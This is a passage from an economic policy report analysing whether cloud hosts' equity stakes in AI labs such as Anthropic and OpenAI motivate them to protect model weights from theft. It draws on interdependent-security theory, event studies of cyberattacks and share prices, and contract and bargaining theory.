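The example so far assumes that Amazon holds the only copy of the model. If two other hosts also hold copies, and each independently faces a 20 percent yearly chance of theft, the chance that neither copy is stolen in a given year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. Amazon's measure helps only in those years, because in other years a thief gets the model anyway.

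The measure lowers the chance of at least one theft from 48.8 percent to 45.6 percent, so a five-point improvement at Amazon is only a 3.2-point improvement overall. Amazon's saving, counting all its notes, falls from $1.45 billion to about $0.93 billion, which is less than the measure costs.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) analyzes this kind of problem using airline baggage. In the model, an airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but has no time to screen bags that transfer from other airlines. In one illustrative example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that costs it 1,000, and screening costs 185. If it were the only airline, it would screen, because screening would reduce its expected loss by 200. If a second airline doesn't screen, and there is a 10 percent chance of a bomb arriving from there, screening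 reduces the first airline's expected loss by only 180. That is less than screening costs, so the first airline prefers not to screen either.

Each airline will therefore make the same choice about screening that it expects the other to make. There are two Nash equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither airline gains by changing its choice alone: both screen, or neither does. The airlines could remain stuck without screening even though both would be better off if both screened.

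Kunreuther and Heal's version for computer networks is closer to the case of model weights. An intruder who gets into one computer can often reach all the others, whereas a bomb destroys only one plane. Similarly, a theft at one host reduces the value of every shareholder's stake. If each of the other n − 1 computers has a chance q of passing on an infection, the value of protecting one's own computer is multiplied by (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. With q at 0.2 and three hosts, this factor is the 0.64 in the Amazon example.

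The factor approaches zero as the number of unprotected computers grows. Anthropic has disclosed computing deals with at least eight companies. If all eight held the same weights and each of the other seven had a 20 percent chance of theft, Amazon's five-point improvement would lower the overall risk by only about one point, which would be worth $0.3 billion a year to Amazon, counting the notes. The true number of copies may be much smaller.

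The two equilibria can also arise among hosts. For example, three hosts could each have a claim as large as Amazon's, including its notes, and each have the chance to buy the same measure for $1 billion.

| What the other two hosts do | Fall in overall risk if the third buys | Saving to the third |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys | 3.2 points | $0.93 billion |
| One buys | 3.4 points | $0.98 billion |
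| Both buy | 3.6 points | $1.04 billion |

No host would buy the measure first, but the third would buy it once the other two had. Each host would be almost $2 billion a year better off if all three bought it than if none did. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to participants who differ from one another and gives conditions for this kind of tipping, in which a change by a few leads the rest to follow.

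Anthropic's real hosts differ too much for tipping to work through their stakes alone. Google would save at most $0.74 billion from the measure, even if every other copy of the weights were perfectly safe. Hosts without shares would save nothing from protecting a stake. Getting all of them to act would take some other motive, or someone with the power to require it.

Two assumptions may make this overstate or understate the problem. First, Kunreuther and Heal assumed that several failures do no more harm than one. That seems roughly right for a lab's share price, since the first theft would probably do most of the damage. It seems less accurate for harm to outsiders, because a criminal gang and a hostile state might do different things with the same model. If a second theft did as much harm as the first, Amazon's measure would keep its full value. Second, they assumed that thefts at different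 hosts are independent. A determined thief who fails at one host would probably try the next, in which case protecting one copy would achieve even less.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzed three kinds of shared security. In the first, security depends on total effort, as when many people contribute to the strength of a city wall. In the second, it depends on the best effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest one matters. In the third, the weakest link, only the weakest defense counts, as when attackers come over a wall at its lowest point.

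When security is only as good as its weakest link, it's pointless for anyone to do more than the least careful participant. Varian showed that security then depends on the participant with the lowest ratio of benefits to costs. Among hosts with similar costs and no direct losses from theft, that is the one with the smallest stake. If Anthropic kept a model at both Amazon and SpaceX, doubling Amazon's stake would not make the weights safer unless SpaceX also had a reason to improve. Adding hosts makes the problem worse when their costs differ, since each new one might be the new weakest link.

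In Varian's result, participants with identical costs and benefits choose the level of security that is best for the group, however many of them there are, because each one's effort is essential. Similarly, hosts don't each have to own the whole lab to want the level of protection that is best for its owners as a group. Suppose that every host must match the others' protection, that host i pays cᵢ for each further step, and that it owns a fraction αᵢ of the lab. The owners as a group want another step as long as its benefit exceeds the sum of all the hosts' costs. Host i wants it as long as αᵢ times the benefit exceeds cᵢ. These conditions are the same if αᵢ equals host i's share of the total cost.

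Three hosts with equal costs would therefore each need to own a third of the lab. Amazon and Google own much less than that, and other hosts own little or nothing.

Even when the stakes are right, Varian found many equilibria, including one in which nobody makes any effort because nobody else does. The worse equilibria disappear if participants act in turn and can see what the others have done, but participants still make no more effort than the least motivated of them wants to make. Hosts rarely show competitors the details of their security, so they may have trouble reaching even that level.

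Which of these models fits better probably depends on the attacker. A criminal who happens to find a hole in one host's defenses is closer to the independent thefts in the Amazon example. A state determined to steal a particular AI model can study every host and pick the easiest target, which is closer to Varian's weakest link. State attackers seem more likely at the upper security levels, so stakes would probably do the least good there.

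Visible security can also send thieves elsewhere. In an example from Kunreuther and Heal, a householder puts up a sign advertising a burglar alarm, and the burglar tries a neighbor's house instead. The householder loses nothing, because the neighbor owns different things. But if a host's security drives a thief to steal the same weights from another host, the first host still loses αL. It avoids only the part of R that depends on the theft happening in its own data center.

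Stakes and direct losses thus affect a host's incentives differently once there are several copies of the weights. A host worried mainly about its own reputation gains from making itself a harder target than its rivals. An investor-host also has a reason to care about security at the other hosts, and might share a useful warning with them. But it can do little more to protect their copies, and every insecure copy elsewhere reduces the return on its own security spending.

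The analysis above treats the thief's effort as fixed. Varian also modeled a contest between one attacker and one defender, in which only the difference between their efforts matters. If the defender's costs are lower relative to its potential loss than the attacker's are relative to its potential gain, the attacker gives up and the defender makes just enough effort to deter it. Otherwise, the defender makes its maximum effort and the attacker keeps attacking. A larger stake could in principle move a host from the second case to the first. But the draft SL5 standard assumes an attacker with up to $1 billion to spend, and a government may value a frontier model for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's share price.

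### The harm that no stake covers

Suppose that Amazon owned all of Anthropic, held the only copy of the weights and could buy a much stronger measure for $10 billion a year, again lowering the chance of theft by five points. The measure would save Amazon only about $5.5 billion a year, so Amazon would not buy it. Society would lose from that decision if a theft also did more than about $90 billion of outside harm. No good estimate of outside harm exists, and it could be far smaller or larger than this. Amazon's calculation would be the same even if the outside harm were ten times as large.

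Google's own Gemini models come close to this case, because Google both develops and hosts them. It bears the whole commercial loss from a theft, but it still has no financial reason to count the harm to others, such as a hospital that someone attacks with a stolen copy. Selling Amazon and Google the rest of Anthropic would likewise make them bear all of the lab's commercial loss, without giving them a financial reason to count the harm to others.

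The uncounted part can be large even for ordinary crime. Kunreuther and Heal cite research by the economists Ayres and Levitt on LoJack, a hidden device for recovering stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each device protects everybody's car a little. Owners who installed LoJack received less than a tenth of its total benefit to society. That proportion can't be applied to model weights, but it shows that even someone who owns property outright can have far too little reason to protect it.

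A stake helps outsiders indirectly if it leads a host to spend more on security, because that lowers the chance of theft. But the host stops increasing its spending once an extra dollar would save it less than a dollar. Outside harm sometimes becomes a loss to shareholders, for instance if victims win damages from the lab. That part counts toward L instead of H, and the host bears its usual share of it.

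A lab may care more than its shareholders do about the harm a theft could cause other people. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. This gives them a legal reason to take such harm into account. Amazon and Google don't take on that duty by buying shares in Anthropic. A lab could therefore reasonably want more protection for its weights than even a cloud provider with a large stake would choose to provide.

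Regulation and fines can address outside harm, which a stake does not. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that harm to third parties may justify regulation, and compare it to building codes, because a collapsing building hurts people other than its owner and the owner may not take them into account. A fine for each theft would have to equal (1 − α)L + H to raise the host's spending to the level that is best for society, where α is the host's stake, L is the owners' loss and H is the outside harm. A stake reduces only the first term, so the fine for a host with a 14.6 percent stake would still have to cover 85.4 percent of the owners' loss and all of the outside harm.

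If the host instead had to compensate the lab in full, its stake would not change what it gains from preventing theft. The host would bear R + L whether or not it owned shares, because the payment would restore the value of everyone's holding, including its own. Varian shows that full compensation can backfire when security depends on the weakest link, because a participant who always receives it has no reason to make an effort. A lab might then neglect its own passwords and staff. He finds that a negligence rule works better. Under that rule, a court sets a standard of care, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. Both the lab and the host then have a reason to meet the standard, if the court can tell what each of them did.

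## Interests that strengthen or cancel the effect of a stake

The host's direct loss from a theft, R, combines several interests, and some of them make a theft cheaper for the host instead of more expensive. One way to break it down is:

R = C + F + Q + M − G − βK

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the host's loss | Where it mainly applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Profit lost on the lab's future cloud spending | Usually raises it | All hosts |
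| F | Marketplace fees and revenue shares lost | Raises it | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
| Q | Profit lost when other customers leave | Raises it | The host that the thief broke into |
| M | Damage to the host's own products that use the lab's models | Raises it | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models |
| G | Gain to the host's competing models | Lowers it, unless the theft hurts them too | Amazon, Google, Microsoft |
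| βK | The host's fraction β of a competing lab's gain K | Lowers it, with the same exception | Amazon, Microsoft |

This breakdown is reasoned from the disclosed deals and general theory, and no published work tests it.

### Cloud spending and fees

If a theft drives away a lab's customers, the lab needs less computing and could spend less with its cloud providers. But Anthropic owes Amazon and Google fixed minimum payments, which protect both companies from much of this loss. They could lose only the spending above those minimums and any business after the contracts end, unless the theft does so much damage that Anthropic can't pay.

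SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic may be able to end its contract with SpaceX at short notice. At full delivery, that contract would bring SpaceX about $37 billion a year. Assuming SpaceX kept 30 percent of that as profit, losing the contract would cost it about $11 billion a year. By comparison, if a theft cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, Google would take a one-time loss of $14.7 billion on its stake. A host whose customer is free to leave may therefore have about as much reason to prevent a theft as a large shareholder does.

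The loss would be smaller if SpaceX could rent the same chips to someone else, which seems likely while demand for chips is this strong. The quarterly revenue of Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026 (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

A lab that blames one host for a theft might also move its work to another. A theft at Amazon could then bring Google more cloud revenue while also reducing the value of Google's shares in Anthropic. C may be negative for hosts that the thief did not steal from.

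Marketplace fees depend more directly on the lab's sales. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to its channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so the partners must have earned at least that much in those six months, or $5.4 billion at an annual rate. If a theft cut marketplace sales by a tenth, the partners would together lose at least $540 million a year. They would recover some of it, because a customer who gives up Claude may well buy another model from the same marketplace.

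The cap on Microsoft's total share of OpenAI's revenue weakens Microsoft's incentive to prevent theft. If the payments would still reach the cap by 2030 after a theft, Microsoft would receive the same amount, but later.

Cloud providers might even gain if a theft made good models cheaper. Taboga draws a parallel with open-source software, which spread from the 1990s. It took business from some software vendors, but companies that controlled infrastructure or customer relationships did well. Amazon's cloud business, for example, sold services built on open-source programs it didn't own. Something similar may be happening with AI. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models, weekly usage rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading US labs fell from 64 to 23 percent, though usage of those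 models still grew nearly fortyfold.

All of that usage runs on someone's servers. A reputable cloud company is very unlikely to offer a model it knows was stolen, so a theft would have this effect only if the thief could disguise the model or use it to build another.

### Reputation with other customers

A cloud company asks thousands of other businesses to trust it with their data. Taboga points out that banks, health services and public administrations need a supplier they can hold contractually liable, and that this assurance may matter more to them than the quality of the model. If a thief copied a famous lab's weights from a cloud company's data center, some of these customers would probably reconsider trusting that company with their data.

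Customers can make a breach public themselves. Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company with more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026, as Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. In the second breach, attackers reached its development machines through another cloud provider that hosted them. Notion, which makes workplace software, then published its own notice that the breaches had affected some of its customers. It is too early to know how much business Fireworks or its provider will lose.

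Reputation gives a host a reason to protect weights only if outsiders can find out where a theft happened. If a lab keeps the same weights at several hosts and a stolen copy turns up abroad, each host can plausibly suggest that the copy came from another host.

### Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models

Microsoft's license lets it build OpenAI's models into its own products. If theft of the weights allowed a competitor to offer the same capabilities, those products would lose part of their advantage. Microsoft would suffer that loss even if it had sold all its OpenAI shares.

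The April 2026 amendment probably increased this loss in some ways and reduced it in others. The license is now non-exclusive, so Microsoft's competitors can lawfully get much of what a theft would have given them, which leaves Microsoft with less to lose.

On the other hand, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would no longer pay it a share of revenue. Microsoft therefore keeps more of each sale and would lose more if the sale disappeared. OpenAI's products also still launch first on Microsoft's cloud in most cases, and a theft could eliminate that head start. The end of exclusivity seems to matter more, but it is hard to be confident without knowing how much of Microsoft's revenue depends on OpenAI's models.

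### When a shareholder prefers its own product

Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova compete with Claude for customers. In its prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic describes the conflicts of interest in such partnerships as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

Economists' standard analysis of companies that own part of a competitor separates financial interest, a right to part of the competitor's profits, from corporate control, the power to make its decisions (Salop and O'Brien, *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, 2000). Salop and O'Brien call a financial interest without any control "silent". Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic come close to this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of such shares as "primarily strategic business partners".

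A company with a silent interest in a competitor adds its share of the competitor's profit to its own. Suppose Google wins a customer who was worth $100 in profit to Anthropic. Google loses $13.40 through its 13.4 percent stake, so it still comes out ahead if the customer brings it more than $13.40 in profit. A silent interest makes a company compete a little less hard, but doesn't make it want its competitor to win.

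The same arithmetic applies to a theft. Suppose the host owns a fraction α of the lab, and the host's own model gains d dollars in value for each dollar the lab loses. If nothing else mattered, the host would gain overall from a theft whenever d was greater than α. If the business went instead to a competing lab in which the host owned a fraction β, and d was that lab's gain per dollar lost, the host would gain whenever d was greater than α/β.

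| Host and the weights it guards | Who might gain | The host gains overall if they capture more than |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Anthropic's weights | Gemini | 13.4% of Anthropic's loss |
| Amazon, Anthropic's weights | Nova | 14.6%, or 23.6% counting all its notes |
| Amazon, Anthropic's weights | OpenAI | More than twice Anthropic's loss |
| Amazon, OpenAI's weights | Anthropic | Between about 8% and 41% of OpenAI's loss |
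| Microsoft, OpenAI's weights | Microsoft's own models | About 23% |
| Microsoft, Anthropic's weights | OpenAI | About 0.4% of Anthropic's loss |

These thresholds are rough because the stakes come from different dates and share counts. They also leave out cloud spending, fees, reputation and the license, which generally give a provider more reason to prevent theft. The range for Amazon as a host of OpenAI's weights depends on how much of its promised $50 billion it has invested and whether its Anthropic notes count as part of its stake. Microsoft's threshold for Anthropic would be higher if it owns more than the shares it bought in November.

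Amazon's stake in OpenAI barely weakens its interest in protecting Anthropic. But Microsoft's stake in Anthropic is tiny compared with its stake in OpenAI, so on investment grounds alone Microsoft would lose very little from a theft of Claude's weights and could easily gain.

Salop and O'Brien also consider a shareholder that controls a competitor but has only a small claim on the competitor's profits. This can harm competition more than a full merger would, because the shareholder keeps all of its own product's gain and bears little of the competitor's loss. At the extreme, it might stop selling the competitor's product.

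No cloud company controls Anthropic in this sense, since none can set its prices or choose its board. But each controls some of the defenses around the weights it hosts, and for those defenses its position somewhat resembles the controlling shareholder's. This is more likely to lead a cloud company to spend too little on security than to commit sabotage. Fears that a host might take the weights itself are a separate matter.

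Whether rival models would gain from a theft depends on how it hurts the lab. If customers left Anthropic because they no longer trusted its security, Google's Gemini could gain many of them. If the thief used the weights to sell a cheap competitor to Claude, Gemini would face that competitor too and might lose as much as Claude. If a foreign intelligence service kept the model for its own use, neither company's sales would change much, even if the theft was very dangerous for other people.

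### What share prices suggest about the size of the loss

Researchers can't cleanly measure how stealing a frontier model's weights affects a lab's value from any theft so far. Event studies, which measure how a company's share price moves around an announcement, may be the best substitute.

*Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2021) exam​ines attacks in which hackers took personal information from US companies. The full sample has 307 attacks on 224 companies between 2005 and 2017. For 165 of the attacks, the paper reports abnormal returns, the part of a share price change that wider market movements don't explain.

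The average abnormal return was −0.84 percent over the three days around the announcement. When the hackers took financial information, such as card or social security numbers, the average was −1.09 percent. Otherwise it was −0.23 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Direct costs explain little of these losses. Kamiya and colleagues found that, in 75 attacks followed by share price falls, investigations, repairs and penalties made up only about 1 percent of the $104 billion in lost market value. Stulz suggests in *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?* that an attack can reveal unknown weaknesses, so that customers buy less and the company has to spend more on protection. An AI lab could suffer in the same way, particularly one that markets itself as careful.

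In the same study, shares of other companies in the victim's industry fell by an average of 0.37 percent over three days, so investors seem to have treated an attack more as a warning about the whole industry than as an opportunity for competitors. If the same held for AI, a theft from Anthropic would hurt Gemini too. But customers' personal data is very different from a lab's main product, so this is only weak evidence about G.

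Newer evidence is less settled. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examines 54 filings by 36 companies under a 2023 US rule that requires listed companies to disclose serious incidents. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07 percent from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49 percent, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43 percent.

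Block did not adjust for movements in the wider market. The study also sorted companies by their current size, so a company that shrank after an attack was more likely to count as small. The study may therefore exaggerate the gap between small and large companies, though one incident plausibly matters less to a company with many businesses.

Most of the wider literature finds small losses. *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)* (2025) cites a review in which about three quarters of 45 event studies found a statistically significant effect, and a meta-analysis of 19 studies with abnormal returns between −0.8 and −2.3 percent over a three-day window. It also mentions a much larger estimate from researchers who compared breached companies with similar ones that had not been breached, and found losses of 15 to 18 percent over the following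 year. Other events have more time to affect prices over a year, but a three-day window would miss damage that customers and investors notice slowly.

Criminal cases over stolen trade secrets are a closer match to weight theft, since the thief takes something that the company uses to make its products. Announcements of such cases in the US seem to have had little effect on the victims' share prices. But economists have found clear damage to companies targeted by espionage, so investors may be slow to recognize the harm.

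### DeepSeek and Kimi as comparisons

Strong models have also suddenly become available from new sources. In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, whose weights anyone could download. In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a larger model that it also presented as open. Taboga compares price changes in financial markets around the two releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
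|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Anthropic (futures) | Not available | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | Not available | −5.0% |
| Zhipu AI, a Chinese lab | Not available | −35.1% |

The DeepSeek episode cost Nvidia roughly $590 billion in market value, according to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026). But investors were reacting largely to DeepSeek's claim that it had trained its model cheaply, which suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. A stolen copy of Claude would not suggest this, since Anthropic would already have paid to train it.

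Kimi K3 is a better comparison. It performed almost as well as the best US models and was not especially cheap, so the main news was that customers had another serious supplier. Other Chinese labs lost the most, while Anthropic and OpenAI lost much less.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a release. Both releases came during earnings seasons, and the July window also included a broader fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges before either company had listed, and Taboga warns that such prices may carry limited information.

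Taboga attributes the uneven losses to the fact that customers buy a service, and the weights are only one part of it. The service also includes software that connects the model to tools, enough chips to answer quickly, and a company responsible for fulfilling the contract. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted it. A thief would face the same shortage of chips and would have trouble selling openly to large businesses, which limits L, the loss to the lab's owners.

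A theft could still hurt a lab more than a competitor's release does, because it would damage the trust that helps protect the lab from cheaper competitors. The release of Kimi K3 gave Anthropic's customers no reason to doubt Anthropic's security.

In the example of a $1 billion measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft at Amazon from 20 to 15 percent, the result depends heavily on which comparison is right. The table counts all of Amazon's notes.

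| Fall in Anthropic's share price | Basis for the figure | Amazon's loss | Yearly saving from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84% | Average attack in Kamiya and colleagues | $2.4 billion | $0.12 billion |
| 1.8% | Anthropic futures around Kimi K3 | $5.2 billion | $0.26 billion |
| 10% | Assumption in the original example | $28.9 billion | $1.45 billion |
| 17% | Nvidia around DeepSeek R1 | $49.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
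| 35.1% | Zhipu AI around Kimi K3 | $101.4 billion | $5.1 billion |

At the first two figures, Amazon's stake would justify only a small part of the cost. At the last two, it would justify the whole cost, but those figures come from companies in quite different positions from Anthropic's. On balance, the evidence suggests an initial fall of a few percent, with a much larger loss possible if the thief became a serious competitor or customers lost faith in the lab.

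### Large stakes in very large companies

Amazon's market value passed $3 trillion in August 2026, as PYMNTS's *Amazon's AI Business Helps It Top $3 Trillion Market Cap* (2026) reported. At that value, its Anthropic shares are worth about 5.4 percent of the company, or 9.6 percent counting all its notes. If Alphabet and Microsoft were also worth $3 trillion each, Google's stake in Anthropic would be worth 4.9 percent of Alphabet, and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, at its October 2025 value, would be worth 4.5 percent of Microsoft. If either company is worth more, its percentage is lower.

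A 10 percent fall in Anthropic's shares would therefore reduce Amazon's value by about 1 percent, even counting the notes. Amazon's shareholders would notice, but the company's share price often moves more than that for other reasons.

Reputation could easily matter as much. The $20 billion direct loss that would by itself justify the $1 billion measure is about two thirds of a percent of Amazon's market value. The average attack studied by Kamiya and colleagues cost the victim a slightly larger percentage of its market value. But Block found no average loss among larger companies, so a theft might also do almost no harm to Amazon's reputation.

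### Who inside the host gets the benefit

The people who hire guards and vet technicians in a data center do not manage the company's investments, although this report has so far treated a host as a single decision-maker that counts all its gains and losses together. A security measure increases the cloud division's costs, while the loss it prevents on the stake would appear in the parent company's investment results. A manager whose bonus depends on the division's costs, growth and reliability may therefore consider the expense but not the prevented loss.

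The way companies record these gains probably widens the gap. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic position in the first quarter of 2026. Of that, $12.3 billion came from revaluing its holdings after Anthropic raised money at a higher price. Data center managers could not have claimed credit for that increase, and a year without a theft would not appear in the accounts.

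Paying managers in the cloud provider's shares only slightly strengthens their incentive to prevent theft. If a theft lowered the value of Anthropic's shares by 10 percent, a security manager with $1 million of Amazon stock would lose about $9,600, counting Amazon's notes. Reducing the yearly chance of theft by five percentage points would therefore be worth about $480 a year to the manager, less than a small change in salary.

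Managers may feel a breach more directly than an investment loss. Kamiya and colleagues found that after an attack in which hackers took financial information, chief executives' bonuses fell by 5 percentage points as a share of their pay, although their total pay did not change significantly. Boards also became more likely to monitor risk across the company. These results concern chief executives and are weak evidence about less senior managers, but they suggest that the host's own reputation, part of R, may influence managers more than its share of the lab's loss does.

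A host's chief executive and finance chief can compare the investment with the security budget, and they would probably have to approve any project costing billions, such as a new isolated building. A stake might therefore influence a few very large decisions. It is less likely to affect routine work that a lab can't easily check, such as vetting technicians. A host could reduce this difference by paying for such work from a central budget or by judging managers on the results of security tests, but owning shares does not by itself change anyone's bonus.

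## Who can set security requirements

A cloud provider left to itself may spend too little on protecting a lab's weights, but the lab can ask for stronger security and offer to pay for it. If that works, the provider's equity stake in the lab may not matter much.

### When the lab can simply pay

The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbor's farm and damage the crops. Suppose the damage is $12 a year and a fence costs $9 a year. If the law makes the rancher pay for the damage, the rancher will build the fence to save $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will pay for the fence and save the same $3. The law determines who pays, but the fence gets built either way, as long as the two can bargain cheaply and each can check that the other has kept the deal.

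The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of a $1 billion security measure at Amazon. If a theft would cut Anthropic's share price by 10 percent, the measure is worth about $5.5 billion a year to Anthropic's shareholders as a group. A host with no shares would want at least $1 billion to carry it out. Amazon would already save $800 million on its shares, so a payment of roughly $230 million would be enough. The payment has to exceed the missing $200 million because Amazon's shares lose value equal to 14.6 percent of whatever Anthropic pays. If Amazon's notes are counted too, it would need no payment. In each case someone has a reason to pay for the measure, and the stake changes only how much the lab has to contribute.

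Anthropic could afford it. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion before its IPO and still had $131 billion on hand. By Lichtenberg's figures, the IPO was to raise another $81.3 billion.

Coase's argument works best for protection that a lab can describe and inspect, such as a locked cage, a particular chip or a limit on how fast data can leave a building. The lab can send someone to check, and withhold payment if the protection is missing. The argument doesn't cover people outside the bargain. Future victims of a stolen model can't pay the host for protection in advance, because they don't know they will be victims.

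### Work that a contract can't pin down

Some protections are hard to write into a contract. A contract can require two badges at every door, but it can't easily ensure that a supervisor turns away a familiar contractor who has forgotten a badge. Economists distinguish effort the customer can't see from effort the customer can see but couldn't prove in court.

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), and Hart and John Moore, in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), were mainly concerned with effort that both sides can see but a court can't confirm. They start from the fact that contracts are incomplete. When something comes up that the contract doesn't cover, the asset's owner decides what happens to it. This power affects behavior before anyone uses it, because each side can foresee how strong its bargaining position will be later.

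Suppose Amazon could rebuild a data hall for Anthropic at a cost of $600 million. The rebuild would be worth $1 billion to Anthropic and nothing to anyone else, but the design is too open-ended to specify in a contract beforehand. The two companies would therefore have to agree on a price after Amazon had spent its money. If they split the $1 billion equally, Amazon would get $500 million and lose $100 million. Expecting this loss, Amazon doesn't rebuild the hall, although doing so would create $400 million more in value than it costs. Economists call this the hold-up problem. A lab has the same problem if it rewrites its software for one host's chips and then faces a higher price for them.

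In this theory, ownership helps because it brings control. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic don't give them control, so the theory supports a merger, or a lab building its own data centers, more than it supports stakes like these. The shares do slightly reduce each company's incentive to extract money from Anthropic. If Amazon extracts an extra $100, it loses $14.60 on its shares and still gains $85.40.

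An equity stake does more to encourage security work that the lab can't see. The lab can't pay for that work or bargain over it afterwards, so avoiding its own losses is nearly the host's only reason to do it. Paying for the visible work may even do harm. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for tasks an employer can measure draw effort away from tasks it can't. A host that earns a bonus for passing inspections may therefore neglect security work that inspections don't measure.

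The case for equity therefore depends on how much of a cloud provider's security work a well-funded lab cannot observe, even with good inspectors. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the provider's stake barely affects the incentives of the supervisors and log analysts who do that work.

### What a host can ask of the lab

A cloud provider that owns part of a lab also has reason to care about the defenses the lab is responsible for, including its passwords, researchers and code. It can't vote for better defenses at Anthropic, where the founders' company and the trust hold control. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Anthropic meets Nasdaq's definition of a "controlled company". A provider that wanted a stricter security policy there would have to persuade the people in control.

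The FTC staff study of January 2025 is the best source on softer kinds of influence. In January 2024 the agency legally required the five companies to provide their agreements, including side letters, and documents on regular meetings, board seats and influence over each other's decisions. The companies replied through September 2024. None of the requests mentioned security, so the near-absence of security terms from the study is only weak evidence that the contracts lack them. Staff also anonymized much of what they published. Many findings concern "at least one partnership", and readers often can't tell which.

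At least one partnership let the host's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the host advance notice of important decisions. Neither right lets a host require stronger security. Staff added that companies had used such rights to varying extents and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a lab's daily operations.

One person sat on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years. Microsoft later had an observer seat on OpenAI's board, which let its representative attend meetings without voting. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. OpenAI then promised regular meetings with its main partners and investors, partly to improve "collaboration across safety and security". An observer can ask why a lab hasn't fixed a security weakness, but it is not public whether anyone at Microsoft did so.

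Microsoft and OpenAI also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them. The board considered the risk of releasing a model, which overlaps only partly with the risk of someone stealing it. Its authority was limited even over releases. Microsoft acknowledged to the *New York Times* in 2024 that it had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing before the board reviewed the test.

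Google and Amazon could also make a security milestone a condition of their further funding for Anthropic, which already depends on revenue and capacity milestones. Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic shows how a contract can penalize bad conduct financially. Rijo reports that the notes Broadcom accepts as rent for chips normally carry 9 percent interest, but 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. On $1 billion of notes, the difference is $40 million a year. An investor could tie a similar penalty to a failed security audit, but a lab with more than $100 billion in hand doesn't have to accept such terms.

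A host can also set security requirements as a supplier, without owning equity. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, a cloud company with no known stake in OpenAI, requires OpenAI to use reasonable and appropriate safeguards for its passwords and for the systems it runs on CoreWeave's machines.

### What a lab can ask of the host

The lab's demands matter more for data center security, where its bargaining power depends on how badly it needs the host. In 2023 and 2024, labs needed their hosts very badly. FTC staff cited waits of several months for AI chips, and a developer who said that getting them was impossible without an existing contract or payment in advance. One host wrote in an internal document that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the machines or use them itself. Because hosts can easily find other customers, they have less reason to agree when a lab asks for a more secure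 data center that takes longer and costs more to build.

Anthropic still depends on its hosts in this way. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic's prospectus lists "competitors in which they have invested" among the customers the hosts may put first. Even if a host owns part of one lab, its stake in a second could therefore weaken the first lab's position.

Leaving a host is slow and expensive. Amazon's and Google's own chips were available only in their clouds at the time of the FTC study, and software written for one kind of chip often needs rewriting for another. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. If Anthropic moved all its work off Amazon's cloud, it would still owe Amazon the agreed minimum, about $11 billion a year on average, while also paying another host.

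Two of the five FTC commissioners rejected the fifth section of the staff study, which contains the argument about switching costs, although the commission voted 5–0 to release the study. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick look at three partnerships couldn't support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but praised the new detail on how the partnerships worked. The objection is fair for the section's speculation about competition, and staff said they had not done a formal economic analysis. It applies much less to plain facts such as which chips run in which cloud. The age of the evidence is now a bigger problem, because OpenAI has become free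 to use other clouds and Anthropic has signed most of its large computing contracts since the study was released.

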